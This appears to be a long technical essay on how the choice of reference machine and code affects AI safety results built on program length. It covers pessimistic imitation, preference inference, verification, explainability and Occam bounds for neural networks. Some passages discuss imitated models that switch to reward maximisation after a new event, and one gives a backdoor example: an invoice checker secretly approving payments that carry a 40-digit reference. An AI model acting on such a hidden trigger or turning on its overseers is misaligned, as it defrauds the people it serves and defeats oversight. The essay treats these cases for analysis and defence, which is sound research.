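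Suppose a clerk either pays an invoice or holds it, and three top models put the probability of paying at 90, 70 and 60 percent. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the three models assigns to it, so it pays 60 percent of the time and holds 10 percent of the time. It asks the clerk the remaining 30 percent of the time.

As long as the true model of the clerk is in the top set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the clerk would. Any policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the clerk, so a policy kept within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the clerk. If the clerk would never take an action, the imitator gives it zero probability, and no finite limit on divergence lets the agent take it. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do"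 with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

The models that switch to reward maximisation after a new event now have the opposite effect. If α is small enough, such a model is in the top set when the event happens. Its predictions then differ from those of the honest models, so the lowest probabilities fall and the imitator asks for help. An agent that must stay close to this imitator also needs to be able to ask for help, because there may be no complete policy within its limit.

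### Choosing α without knowing the prior weight

The reference machine returns in the choice of α. Let w be the prior weight of the true model of the demonstrator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that this model stays in the top set forever with a probability of at least

1 − α/w.

They recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w. With a universal prior, w is 2^(−K(μ)), where μ is now the demonstrator's policy. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits on U, keeping the chance of failure below one percent requires α to be below about 10^(−303). If K(μ) is 1,020 bits on V, α has to be about a million times smaller. If designers switched from U to V but kept the old α, it would be about 10,000 times larger than w, and the theorem would no longer guarantee anything.

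They could choose an extremely small α to be safe on many machines, but a smaller α puts more models in the top set and leads to more requests for help. Take the imitator's probability of asking at each step, cube it and add up the results over all time. The expected total is at most

A × α^(−3) × (24/w + 12),

where A is the number of possible actions. Since the total is finite, the imitator asks less and less often. But if α is a fixed fraction of w, every extra bit in the description of the demonstrator multiplies the bound by about 16, and 20 extra bits multiply it by about 10^24.

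The bound can be far too pessimistic. In a toy example, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulate an imitator that learns to make restaurant choices for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It considers 531,441 models of the employee it is copying, with α set to 10^(−14). In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times, and no client quit. If the models start with equal weights, the formula gives a bound of about 2 × 10^50. The true model also has a fairly large prior weight here, because the designers chose a short list of models that was certain to include it.

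Cohen, Hutter and Nanda offer no guidance on estimating w in the general case, and they acknowledge that there are "no clear desiderata" for choosing the programming language that determines it. As with the 2020 pessimistic agent, letting the demonstrator act alone for a while can help. If half the models confidently predict the wrong action, one step nearly doubles the true model's weight. But models take much longer to eliminate if each differs from the true model only at a different later step. The guarantee also assumes that the true model is on the list, which is unlikely for a real person.

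Restricting the list to programs that run in linear time makes the imitator computable in principle, but nobody has a practical way to approximate it for a large language model. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a related but more modest method that uses a handful of existing models. The method draws a candidate output from a randomly chosen model, compares the probabilities that all the models assign to it, and is less likely to accept it if some of those probabilities are low. After a set number of rejections, it abstains.

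In the strictest version, the chance of producing an output in any one round equals the lowest probability any model gives it. Suppose three models assign probabilities of 30, 20 and 0.1 percent to a harmful answer. The sampler then has a 0.1 percent chance of producing it in each round, and at most a 1 percent chance over ten rounds.

This avoids α and the universal prior, but the protection depends on which models the designers include. If all three gave the harmful answer a high probability, the sampler would often produce it. Where a catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse an ensemble of models without a strong argument that it covers every relevant hypothesis about what the trusted people would do.

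## Impossibility proofs about learning values and verifying AI systems

Researchers have also used program length to argue that three approaches to safe AI cannot work. The first is to use people's behaviour to infer what they want, then build an AI that pursues it. The second is to prove that an AI's outputs comply with a policy, and the third is to explain the AI's behaviour completely. The arguments against all three contain correct theorems, but what those theorems imply for a real system depends heavily on the reference machine.

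### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer a person's goals from their actions. Most methods assume that people choose well apart from random slips. Since people also make systematic mistakes, a more realistic method has to infer both what someone wants and what mistakes they make in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that neither behaviour nor a preference for simple explanations can separate the two.

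Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with a reward function R and a planner p. R scores every action in every situation. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skills and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the AI already knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so more observation can't help.

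With a suitable planner, every reward function is compatible with every policy. An AI that knows only the policy therefore can't rule out any reward function. Whatever it does, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the largest possible loss. The usual solution is Occam's razor, which here means preferring the planner and reward function that together have the shortest program.

Suppose the invoice clerk tries to pay honest suppliers but sometimes falls for a forged letterhead. The intended pair is a reward for paying honest suppliers and a planner that is bad at spotting forgeries. Armstrong and Mindermann give three "degenerate" pairs that produce exactly the same behaviour:

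| Planner | Reward | What the clerk wants, on this account | What an AI maximising the reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the reward and follow π | 0 for everything | Nothing | Anything |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 | To do exactly what they do, mistakes included | Copy the clerk, mistakes included |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 | To do anything else | Anything the clerk wouldn't do |

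We can also reverse both halves of the intended pair, so that the clerk wants to pay forgers but is very bad at it. An AI that maximised the reversed reward would pay every forger it could find.

The degenerate pairs have short programs for two reasons:

- A program for any compatible pair becomes a program for π with one short addition, an instruction to apply the planner to the reward.
- A program for π becomes a program for any of the degenerate pairs with another short addition.

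If the additions take c bits in total, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest compatible pair. Reversing a pair also takes only a short addition, so the intended pair and its opposite have nearly the same complexity.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the intended pair is longer than the degenerate ones, and their arguments for this are informal. The intended pair has to describe human biases in great detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, both across cultures and with their own earlier judgements. And nobody has found a simple way to infer values from behaviour, despite a very long search.

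Other measures of simplicity don't favour the intended pair either. If complexity also includes the logarithm of a program's running time, the planner in the second row gains only about ten bits when there are 1,000 available actions, because it has to run π once for each action. Armstrong and Mindermann also show how to avoid most of this extra time. Penalising only the complexity of the reward favours the first row, and penalising only the complexity of the planner favours the other two.

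### What the argument assumes about the language

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their claim is false in some languages. A language could encode the intended pair as 00 and give every other pair an extremely long program. Since the constant in the invariance theorem can be arbitrarily large, they restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which making a degenerate pair or reversing a pair never adds more than c bits. They suggest choosing a value of c that "we feel is intuitively low enough".

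Every universal machine meets this condition for some c, because each of these operations is a fixed program. The proved part of the argument therefore holds on every machine, but the value of c varies. On the machine that encodes the intended pair as 00, c is enormous, because that machine can't use the stored pair to build anything else.

A small c doesn't rule out a machine that favours the intended pair, though. Let V have three rules:

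- On the input 00, print the intended pair.
- On an input that begins with 01, run the rest on U, with the intended pair available as a library.
- On an input that begins with 1, run the rest on U as usual.

If turning the library into a degenerate pair takes 40 bits on U, that pair takes 42 bits on V and the intended pair takes 2. V is about as "reasonable" as U, since c is about 40 on both. Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs within c bits of each other "comparable", but with a gap of 40 bits, a universal prior based on V gives the intended pair about a trillion times the weight of any of the degenerate pairs.

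V doesn't solve the problem, because its builder must already know the intended pair. Someone who knew it could give the reward function directly to the AI. Another builder could store the reversed pair under 00 and get an equally reasonable machine that strongly favours the opposite of what the person wants. Choosing between these machines means deciding what the person values, which is what Occam's razor was supposed to do.

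A language with general human concepts would be more useful. It might have basic words for wanting, regretting and being fooled, without containing any particular person's values. Armstrong has suggested that splitting behaviour into goals and mistakes feels simple to us because we do it with our theory of mind, the ability to attribute thoughts and wishes to others. That ability is very hard to write as code. If designers built it into a language, they would be doing more than restating the answer, because the same language would work for the clerk and for everyone else.

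But the language would have to include standards for what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call such standards "normative assumptions" and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. Putting them into the language's basic vocabulary is one way to make these assumptions. It might be a good way, but people would have to defend the vocabulary on moral and psychological grounds. Its brevity would not be evidence that it was right.

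### Could Occam's razor be enough after all?

One critic replied that the conjecture may be false, because the shortest program for a person's policy may work by representing what the person wants and then planning for it imperfectly. The shortest programs for the degenerate pairs would then contain the program for the intended pair, so they would be slightly longer. The complexity of the intended pair is no objection, since the policy is complex too.

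The critic also thought the argument proved too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe with initial conditions and laws. One could instead split that history into an empty void and a law that lists everything that will happen, or into initial conditions that contain all of history and laws that do nothing. These splits are also nearly as short as the shortest one, but most people don't conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

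Armstrong answered that physicists are trying to predict what happens, which is like finding the policy π, and enough data would let them do it. But no amount of data determines how to split π into a planner and a reward. He also compared the planner-reward pairs to compressed files. The file for the intended pair unpacks into the policy and a detailed account of the person's biases, while the files for the degenerate pairs unpack into the policy and almost nothing else, because in those pairs the person is always right or always wrong. The intended file must therefore be longer, unless a short rule derives the biases from the policy.

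The critic objected that this assumes its conclusion, since such a rule might exist. Armstrong agreed that one might, but thought the failure to find one was evidence against its existence. The critic also suspected that Occam's razor was insufficient, but for other reasons, including the possibility of a malign universal prior.

The conjecture is unproved, as the critic says. But even if the intended pair is the shortest, it is at most c bits shorter than the degenerate pairs and its own reversal. If c is 40 and the two compiler constants add up to 350, the order could be reversed on another machine. The pessimistic conjecture could be much more robust. If the intended pair is 10,000 bits longer than the degenerate ones on U, it is also longer on every machine whose constants with U add up to less than 10,000.

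An ordinary convention could reverse the ranking. Economists usually maximise a benefit, while control engineers often minimise a cost. In a language with "minimise" built in, the shortest account of the clerk might be that the clerk is trying, imperfectly, to minimise a cost made up mainly of payments to forgers. An AI that mistook this cost function for a reward function would try to maximise it, and so would pay the forgers.

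### A theorem about verifying AI

Even if designers know what they want an AI to do, they still have to check that it does so. Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that no fixed verifier can certify every safe output. He encodes each interaction as a record x containing the input, the AI's output and the policy the output must satisfy. For a self-driving car, these might be the camera data, the decision to brake and a rule about stopping distances. P(x) is the statement that the output complies with the policy. The verifier is a formal theory T that proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can list.

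Hasan's theorem is that, for every n above some threshold, T cannot prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K_U(x) > n.

The proof is much like the one that K_U is uncomputable. Suppose T could prove such a statement for n = 6,000. A program that searched T's proofs for such a statement and printed its x might take 5,025 bits, including 25 for the number 6,000. But T has proved that no program of 6,000 bits or fewer prints x, which is false.

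Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant records above any given complexity. This doesn't follow from the theorem. The obstacle in the proof is proving that K_U(x) > n, but a safety verifier only needs to prove P(x). If the policy is that the car must choose a speed of at most 30 kilometres an hour, the verifier only has to compare two numbers, however complex the camera data is.

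The conclusion is true for some policies that are much harder to check. For example, a policy might require that the software an AI writes never crash. No program can list all such software, so every sound verifier misses infinitely many compliant records. Only finitely many records have a complexity below any given limit, so some of the missed records are above it.

However, this follows from the work of Gödel and Turing in the 1930s, without any use of program length. Keeping software simple does not avoid the problem either. As with the Gödel prior, a short program can search for a contradiction in ZFC and crash if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, the program never crashes, but ZFC cannot prove that.

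Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output. This could make checking much faster, but it doesn't remove the limit he describes. His verifier already accepts any valid proof of P(x) in T, and if T contains no such proof, the AI can't attach one.

The paper fixes a universal machine U at the start and never uses the invariance theorem, which is unnecessary because the same proof works on any machine. But the threshold can differ from machine to machine, and logicians have argued for decades about what such a threshold means.

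### Chaitin's threshold and its critics

Hasan's proof adapts an incompleteness theorem that Chaitin developed in the 1970s. For every sound theory that meets some basic conditions, there is a threshold such that the theory can't prove that any particular string has complexity above it. *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* (Chaitin, 1974) measures the difficulty of proving theorems partly by the number of bits of axioms they require. Chaitin later concluded more broadly that a theorem can't contain more information than the axioms used to prove it. On this view, the threshold seems to measure a theory's strength.

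The broader lesson is false if taken literally. Arithmetic proves that n = n for every whole number n, including a patternless number with a million digits. The theorem about that number has a complexity of about 3.3 million bits, far more than the axioms of arithmetic. The car's speed limit is a similar case because a simple verifier can prove a simple fact about a very complex record.

Other objections concern the threshold itself. In *Algorithmic information theory*, van Lambalgen (1989) critically examined the claim that the field sheds new light on Gödel's theorem. The philosopher Panu Raatikainen later argued that the threshold depends on an arbitrary choice of how to encode Turing machines, and so doesn't reflect the power of the formal theory.

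In a 2001 mailing list exchange, Joe Shipman defended Chaitin's idea that a theory's strength ultimately depends on its information content. Raatikainen (2001), in *Re: Chaitin*, strongly disagreed, and also pointed out that a rigorous proof of Chaitin's theorem has to encode both Turing machines and the sentences of the theory, while Gödel's proof has to encode only the sentences. Porter (2021), in *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, considers a newer defense of Chaitin based on later refinements of the theorem.

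One can see Raatikainen's point by building a machine with two rules:

- On the input 0, search ZFC for a proof that some particular string has a complexity above 1 on this very machine. If the search succeeds, print that string.
- On an input that begins with 1, drop the 1 and run the rest on U.

A standard technique lets a program refer to its own code. If ZFC proved that some string has a complexity above 1 on this machine, the machine would print that string from a one-bit program, and the proof would be wrong. So if ZFC is sound, the machine's search for such a proof never succeeds, and no such proof exists. Yet every string does have a complexity above 1, because each is exactly one bit more complex than on U. ZFC's threshold might be thousands of bits on U, but adding one bit to every program lowers it to 1.

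Peano arithmetic is much weaker than ZFC, but it has the same threshold on this machine, since it can't prove anything about whole numbers that ZFC can't. A different choice of machine can also raise the threshold. If a machine runs only programs that start with a million zeros, no string has a complexity below a million bits on it, and even Peano arithmetic can prove that. A weak theory can therefore have a threshold of a million bits on one machine, while a strong theory has a threshold of one bit on another.

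A machine's halting probability is the chance that it eventually stops when its input is a stream of coin tosses. Robert Solovay constructed a universal machine for which ZFC cannot determine any binary digit of this probability. Calude (2002), in *Chaitin Ω numbers, Solovay machines, and Gödel incompleteness*, proved that the halting probability of any universal machine is also that of another universal machine for which ZFC can determine, at most, the digits before the first 0. What ZFC can prove about a halting probability therefore depends on the machine used to define it, even when the number is the same.

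The same problem affects Hasan's threshold. Suppose the verifier is ZFC and the car obeys the speed limit. On the machine that searches ZFC, every record is above the threshold, because ZFC can't prove "P(x) and K(x) > 1" for any x. On the machine with a million zeros, ZFC can prove "P(x) and K(x) > 999,999" for every compliant record. The car, policy and verifier are the same in both cases, and ZFC can certify the car's speed in both. An engineer who knows that a threshold exists still doesn't know which records are above it, or whether being above it affects verification.

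### A limit on explaining AI

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, similarly argue that an AI can't perform well in a complex environment and also have an explanation that is both completely faithful and understandable. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program, called the interpretation function, can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. They don't define "understandable" and require only that the explanation be short, since nobody can understand a text too long to read.

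Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the AI gives to output y on input x, and let E be the maximum number of bits needed to encode the explanation. C_U(y|x) is the plain (not prefix-free) conditional complexity of y. The theorem is that

−log2 Q(y|x) + E + 2 log2(E + 1) ≥ C_U(y|x) + c,

where the constant c doesn't depend on the AI, the input or the output.

The proof turns a good, well-explained AI into a short description of y. The description contains the explanation, from which the interpretation function recovers the AI's probabilities, and a code that picks out y. The code takes about −log2 Q(y|x) bits because likely outputs get short codes. If every description of y is long, the explanation and the code can't both be short.

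Suppose the right answer to a question has a complexity of 10,000 bits, and the AI gives it a probability of 2^(−2,000). If c were zero, the explanation would need at least 7,975 bits, or about 1,140 characters at seven bits each.

Suzuki and Wang discuss the choice of machine more fully than Hasan does. They prove the invariance theorem and remark that the value of Kolmogorov complexity "does not essentially depend" on the machine. But their constant c is negative, and its magnitude includes three times the length of the interpretation function's program on U. If that program takes 100 kilobytes, c is below −2.4 million, and the inequality holds in the example even if the explanation is empty. A tighter version of one step in the proof would reduce the magnitude of c to about 800,000 bits, which is still far more than the complexity of a typical chatbot reply, since 1,000 words take up only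 about 48,000 bits.

Choosing a machine with the interpretation function built in makes c much smaller, but the bound still can't require an explanation much longer than the output, because a program can always print the output by containing a copy of it. For the 1,000-word reply, the bound could require at most about 6,900 characters, which would take about six minutes to read at the speed Suzuki and Wang use. They note that an explanation of the whole AI must be at least about as long as an explanation of its behaviour on any one input, but this doesn't raise the minimum much if every reply is short.

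Information can also move from the explanation into the interpretation function. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a small model with seven billion parameters takes up 56 billion bits at eight bits per parameter. Someone reading day and night would read only about four billion bits a year. But if the interpretation function contains all the parameters, the model's name is a completely faithful explanation. The theorem still holds, because the interpretation function is so long that c is below −168 billion.

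Suzuki and Wang advise developers to explain the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter most for each application. This is sensible, and the size of current models supports it. The theorem supports the same advice only if there are outputs that are far more complex than the interpretation function is long, and that the AI's own probabilities don't already account for. Even if such outputs exist, Chaitin's theorem means that a fixed theory can't prove that their complexity is above the theory's threshold.

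## Simplicity penalties in machine learning

Nobody can compute K_U, so engineers who want to favour simple models use computable penalties instead. They pick a code for describing models and penalise longer descriptions. The code replaces the reference machine, and anyone can inspect it or try a different one. Whichever code the engineers pick, a short description gives a guarantee about a model's average performance on new data. But the description length of the same network can differ by billions of bits between practical codes, and the guarantee doesn't cover the rare or unfamiliar situations that matter most for safety.

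### Codes, weights and priors

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, treats learning as data compression. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, explain it with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Suppose both have the same 10,000 invoices, and Alice wants to tell Bob which ones are forged. She sends a model h, followed by the bits Bob needs to correct the model's predictions. The length of this two-part code is

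−log2 α(h) − log2 p(labels | invoices, h),

where α is a prior over models that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand.

A crude rule might take 50 bits to describe and need 3,000 bits of corrections, for a total of 3,050. A detailed model that takes 2,000 bits to describe and needs 500 bits of corrections is better, with a total of 2,500. Under a prior with no shorthand for letterheads, the detailed model might take 2,800 bits to describe. Its total would then be 3,300, which is worse than the crude rule's 3,050.

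α can be any prior, because a model with probability α(h) can have a codeword of about −log2 α(h) bits. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* concludes from this that one can describe any preference as a preference for simplicity. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, replace priors and penalties with more general "luckiness functions", and a method built on such a function does well only when the data happen to suit the function.

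The most direct description of a neural network is a compressed file of its parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, a network with a billion parameters takes up 16 billion bits. Quantisation, which rounds the parameters to a few allowed values, can reduce that to about 4 billion bits with a small loss of accuracy. The rounding scheme and the software that runs the network are the reference machine, so their own length doesn't count towards the length of the description.

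Weight decay, a standard part of training, shrinks every parameter (or weight) slightly at each step. In its classic form it amounts to a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) derives the same penalty from a code length by assuming that the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero. If the curve has standard deviation σ, a weight of w costs

w² / (2σ² ln 2)

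bits more than a weight of zero. With σ at 0.1, a weight of 0.3 costs 6.5 extra bits. With σ at 0.2, it costs 1.6. Choosing σ is therefore like choosing a machine.

This code describes the weights, and many sets of weights can produce the same function. In a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, doubling the weights leading into a unit and halving those leading out leaves the network's output unchanged. If each weight was 0.1, the sum of squares for one weight in and one out rises from 0.02 to 0.0425. Musat (2026) adds in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that weight decay is usually applied separately from the rest of the update when training large modern networks, so the classic interpretation no longer holds.

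The last penalty is the KL divergence from a prior over weights, and the designers fix this prior before training. Alice sends a spread of acceptable values for each weight, and she needs fewer bits when the spread is wide. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Specifying a weight as 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes 2.8 bits, but with a standard deviation of 0.5 it takes only 0.6. The KL limit on agents uses the same formula, but it compares the probabilities of actions instead of weights.

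### The Occam bound

These penalties are more than a matter of taste, because a short description limits how far a model's training results can mislead. Suppose the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1, and the n training examples are independent draws from one source. The generalisation gap is the model's average loss over the whole source minus its average loss on the training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

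gap ≤ √( (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ),

where K is the length of that model's description in a prefix-free code. The proof is short:

- For a single model chosen before anyone sees the data, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of a gap above ε at no more than e^(−2nε²).
- Allow each model a failure probability of δ × 2^(−K). By Kraft's inequality, these add up to at most δ over all models.
- Set e^(−2nε²) equal to δ × 2^(−K) and solve for ε.

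For a model with a 100,000-bit description, trained on a million examples, with δ = 0.05, K ln 2 is about 69,315 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the gap is at most √(69,318 / 2,000,000), or 0.186. If another code makes the description 1,000 bits longer, the limit rises to 0.187.

The same 1,000 bits matter far more for a short rule and a small dataset. With 1,000 examples, a 100-bit rule has a gap of at most 0.190. Lengthening the rule to 1,100 bits raises this limit to 0.619, which is useless for a yes-or-no question because tossing a coin gives an expected loss of 0.5.

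The bound holds for every prefix-free code, though a bad code makes it loose for the models of interest. The bound also can't pick out the right model by itself. The two formulas discussed earlier fit the same three observations on the integers 0 to 18. The natural one, f(x) = x, belongs to the family of straight lines, a₁x + a₀, with remainders taken after division by 19. This family has 361 members, so a code can give each one nine bits. The rival formula belongs to the family x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, which also has 361 members.

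A designer who commits to either family in advance gets the same limit on the gap. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* explains that a small family protects against overfitting, where a model does well in training and badly afterwards. A small family doesn't protect against underfitting, where nothing in the family fits even the training data. No theorem identifies which small family will avoid both.

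A code that treats all functions alike doesn't avoid the problem either. After three observations, 19^16 functions (about 288 quintillion) still fit, and they are split equally among the 19 possible answers for an input of 0.

### When the bound doesn't apply

The designers must fix the code before they see the data. Otherwise, an engineer could take a network that has memorised a million random labels and write a code that describes it with the single bit 0. With K = 1, the formula gives a gap of at most 0.0014, even though the network does no better than chance on new examples. The proof does not apply here because the network's short codeword depends on the data.

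Designers can still try several codes if they list them all beforehand. With eight codes, they can use whichever gives the shortest description and add three bits to identify the code, which is negligible in the 100,000-bit example.

The bound also applies to average loss, so it gives weak protection against rare disasters. If the model makes no mistakes on its training examples, a tighter version limits its error rate to (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n. For the 100,000-bit model, that limit is 6.9 percent. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 69 billion correctly labelled examples.

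Suppose somebody adds a secret instruction to an invoice checker to approve any payment whose reference is a certain 40-digit number. The number takes about 133 bits, and the rest of the instruction perhaps 67 more. The training set almost certainly doesn't contain that number, so the training loss stays the same. The limit on the gap rises only from 0.1862 to 0.1864. The checker therefore gets practically the same guarantee with the secret instruction as without it, even though it would now approve fraudulent payments that use the number.

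The last condition is that new examples come from the same source as the training examples. An agent can violate this condition by acting, since its actions change what it sees next. *From SLT to AIT NN generalisation out of distribution*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes avoiding this problem with a Solomonoff-type bound for neural networks, which holds even if conditions change. But such a bound again depends on a universal machine and again leaves it uncertain when the large errors will come.

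### Do trained networks favour simple functions?

Neural networks often generalise well without an explicit complexity penalty, even when they have enough parameters to memorise their training data. One explanation is that their architecture is biased towards simple functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, tested this on a problem small enough for them to measure the bias.

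The researchers used functions that take seven bits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 such functions, about 3 × 10^38. The researchers set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. To measure a function's complexity, they wrote its 128 outputs as a string and applied a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is based on a common method of file compression.

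Individual simple functions came up far more often than individual complex ones. When the random weights were drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, a function's probability fell roughly as 2^(−complexity). The number of functions at each level of complexity grows as 2^complexity, so the two effects cancelled, and the network was about equally likely to produce a function at any level.

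Widening the bell curve to a standard deviation of 8 weakened the preference for simple functions. The simplest functions were still around 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that the network mostly produced those.

Mingard and colleagues then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set. The network with the stronger preference did much better when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. A learner that picked at random among the functions that fit did no better than chance.

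They also discarded every function above a fixed complexity limit. Errors on new inputs were lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity. With a lower limit, the learners usually couldn't fit the training data. Raising the limit above the target's complexity made the random learner steadily worse but hardly affected the network with the stronger bias toward simple functions. So a limit can help, but mainly for a learner without such a bias, and choosing a good limit requires knowing how complex the target is.

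Larger networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs) followed the same pattern. A wider spread of initial weights and more layers led to more errors on new images. These tests used a different measure of complexity, based on how densely a network's decision boundaries are packed.

This is good evidence that some common architectures prefer functions that are simple by ordinary standards, but it doesn't show that they use anything like a universal prior. The initial distribution of weights plays the role of the reference machine, and changing one number in it changed how well the network learned.

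The Lempel-Ziv measure has limits too. As Soler-Toscano and Zenil note, ordinary compressors look for repeated patterns within a fixed window, so they would rate the digits of π as complex. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures, but these are also computable stand-ins for Kolmogorov complexity. The researchers add that much of the recent progress in large models probably comes from biases that training adds to those present at the start.

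Ebtekar and Cohen cite this work as part of their evidence for modelling advanced AI as AIXI. It supports a general preference for simplicity, but the experiments are too coarse to measure the relative weights of particular hypotheses, and Ebtekar and Cohen's safety theorem depends on those weights.

### Compressing language models

Researchers have computed versions of the Occam bound for large language models using actual code lengths. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first bounds that blind guessing would not already satisfy, for models with up to about 800 million parameters. It treated whole documents as samples, which made n small, and only heavily compressed models got non-vacuous bounds.

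*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) points out that those compressed models wrote ungrammatical text, so the limits revealed little about better models. It counts single tokens (words or pieces of words) as samples instead, which extends the method to models with up to 70 billion parameters.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) applies to models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. The complexity term is essentially the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by the number of training tokens. At four bits per parameter, that is about 0.2 bits per token.

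Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a much shorter code. It records how to train a copy of the model instead of recording the parameters:

- The copy, or student, generates possible training texts, using random numbers that anyone with the same seed can reproduce.
- A better-trained teacher model picks one of them, in such a way that the picks look like the teacher's own writing.
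- The code stores only the number of the chosen text. The student trains on it, and the process repeats.

Each choice adds roughly the KL divergence between teacher and student to the code's length, so the code grows only where the two disagree. Someone with the list of numbers can rebuild the student exactly without the teacher. For models trained with the 20-token recipe, the code took around one bit per parameter, and less as the models grew.

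The guarantee depends heavily on the choice of code. In a simplified form of the bound, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the average loss on new text can exceed the training loss by at most about 2.1 nats per token if the model is described with four bits per parameter, and by at most about 0.7 if it is described with one. Both limits are informative, because guessing uniformly at random has a loss of 10.8 nats per token.

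Compiler constants hardly matter at this scale. A model with a billion parameters trains on 20 billion tokens under this recipe, so an extra million bits of description adds only 0.00005 bits per token. Yet the four-bit and one-bit codes differ by 3 billion bits. The invariance theorem doesn't limit this difference, because it applies to universal machines, and these codes can capture only certain kinds of regularity.

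An older method, prequential coding, describes a model by compressing all the data it trained on. For a network with 100 million parameters, Qiu and colleagues found that this code took over 3.2 billion bits, more than the uncompressed parameters. Their own code took less than 400 million bits.

Which of two models counts as simpler can also depend on the code. Any code with a fixed number of bits per parameter gives a larger network a longer description. Under requential coding, larger networks that reached the same loss had shorter descriptions, even as the number of parameters grew a hundredfold. Combining the predictions of up to eight networks shortened the description further. A penalty based on requential coding would therefore favor larger networks that a penalty based on parameter counts would discourage.

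Qiu and colleagues acknowledge limitations of requential coding. It describes the student exactly but the teacher only approximately. Producing the code can take time exponential in the KL divergence, so they calculated its length without producing it. The length never falls, even if the student forgets what it learned earlier. The decoder includes the student's starting weights, training rule and random seed, so these are part of the reference machine and don't add to the code length.

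### Description lengths that approach Kolmogorov complexity

Two recent lines of work try to connect practical penalties to program length itself. Shaw and colleagues prove that there are universal two-part codes, under which the shortest total description of any data is at most a constant longer than under any other two-part code. This is the invariance theorem applied to models. It holds for any universal machine, but the constant depends on the machine.

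No finite network can use such a code in full, so they construct a series of transformers (the type of network behind current language models) that approaches it. A set of learnable tokens in front of the input stores a program, and the other weights act as an interpreter that runs it. More layers let the program run longer, and more tokens give it more memory. Under the prior, each bit of the stored program adds about one bit to the description length. As the networks grow, the length of the shortest total description approaches that of the universal one, up to a constant.

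The simplicity penalty depends on where the network stores its program. Storing it in the ordinary internal layers would, with the known construction, require a number of weights that grows with the square of the program's length. Shaw and colleagues take this as a possible sign that standard ways of compressing those layers are far from ideal.

They also built a version that ordinary training methods can optimise. It uses a KL penalty and a flexible prior that adapts during training. They tested it on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. The last column of the table shows how well the networks did on test inputs unlike those in training, including longer strings.

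| Starting weights | Training objective | Description of the weights, in bits | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fit the data | not applicable | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Fit the data and keep the description short | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Written by hand | Fit the data and keep the description short | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The penalty correctly ranked the handwritten solution first, since it had by far the shortest description and was the only one that generalised. But training from random weights produced a solution whose description was over 3,000 times as long. For these lengths and a million examples, the Occam bound gives a gap of at most 0.017 for the handwritten solution and 0.985 for the trained one. In a simpler network, Shaw and colleagues traced part of the problem to the adaptive prior, which collapsed into a single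 broad peak although the short solution needed several narrow ones.

A better optimiser might close much of that distance, but there is no general way to confirm that it has found the shortest description, just as there is none for K_U itself. Adriaans and Vitanyi note in *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* that as a search finds shorter and shorter two-part codes, the models can fit the data worse before they fit it better.

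Musat connects program length to the size of a network's weights. His theorem covers looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly, with weights that are whole multiples of a fixed step. If every non-zero weight is one step in size, the theorem is about how many non-zero weights a network needs to compute a function f. The smallest possible number approaches

K(f) / log2 K(f)

as K(f) grows. The logarithm appears because a weight carries information through its position. Picking one place out of about a million takes 20 bits, so a single non-zero weight can store about 20 bits of a program.

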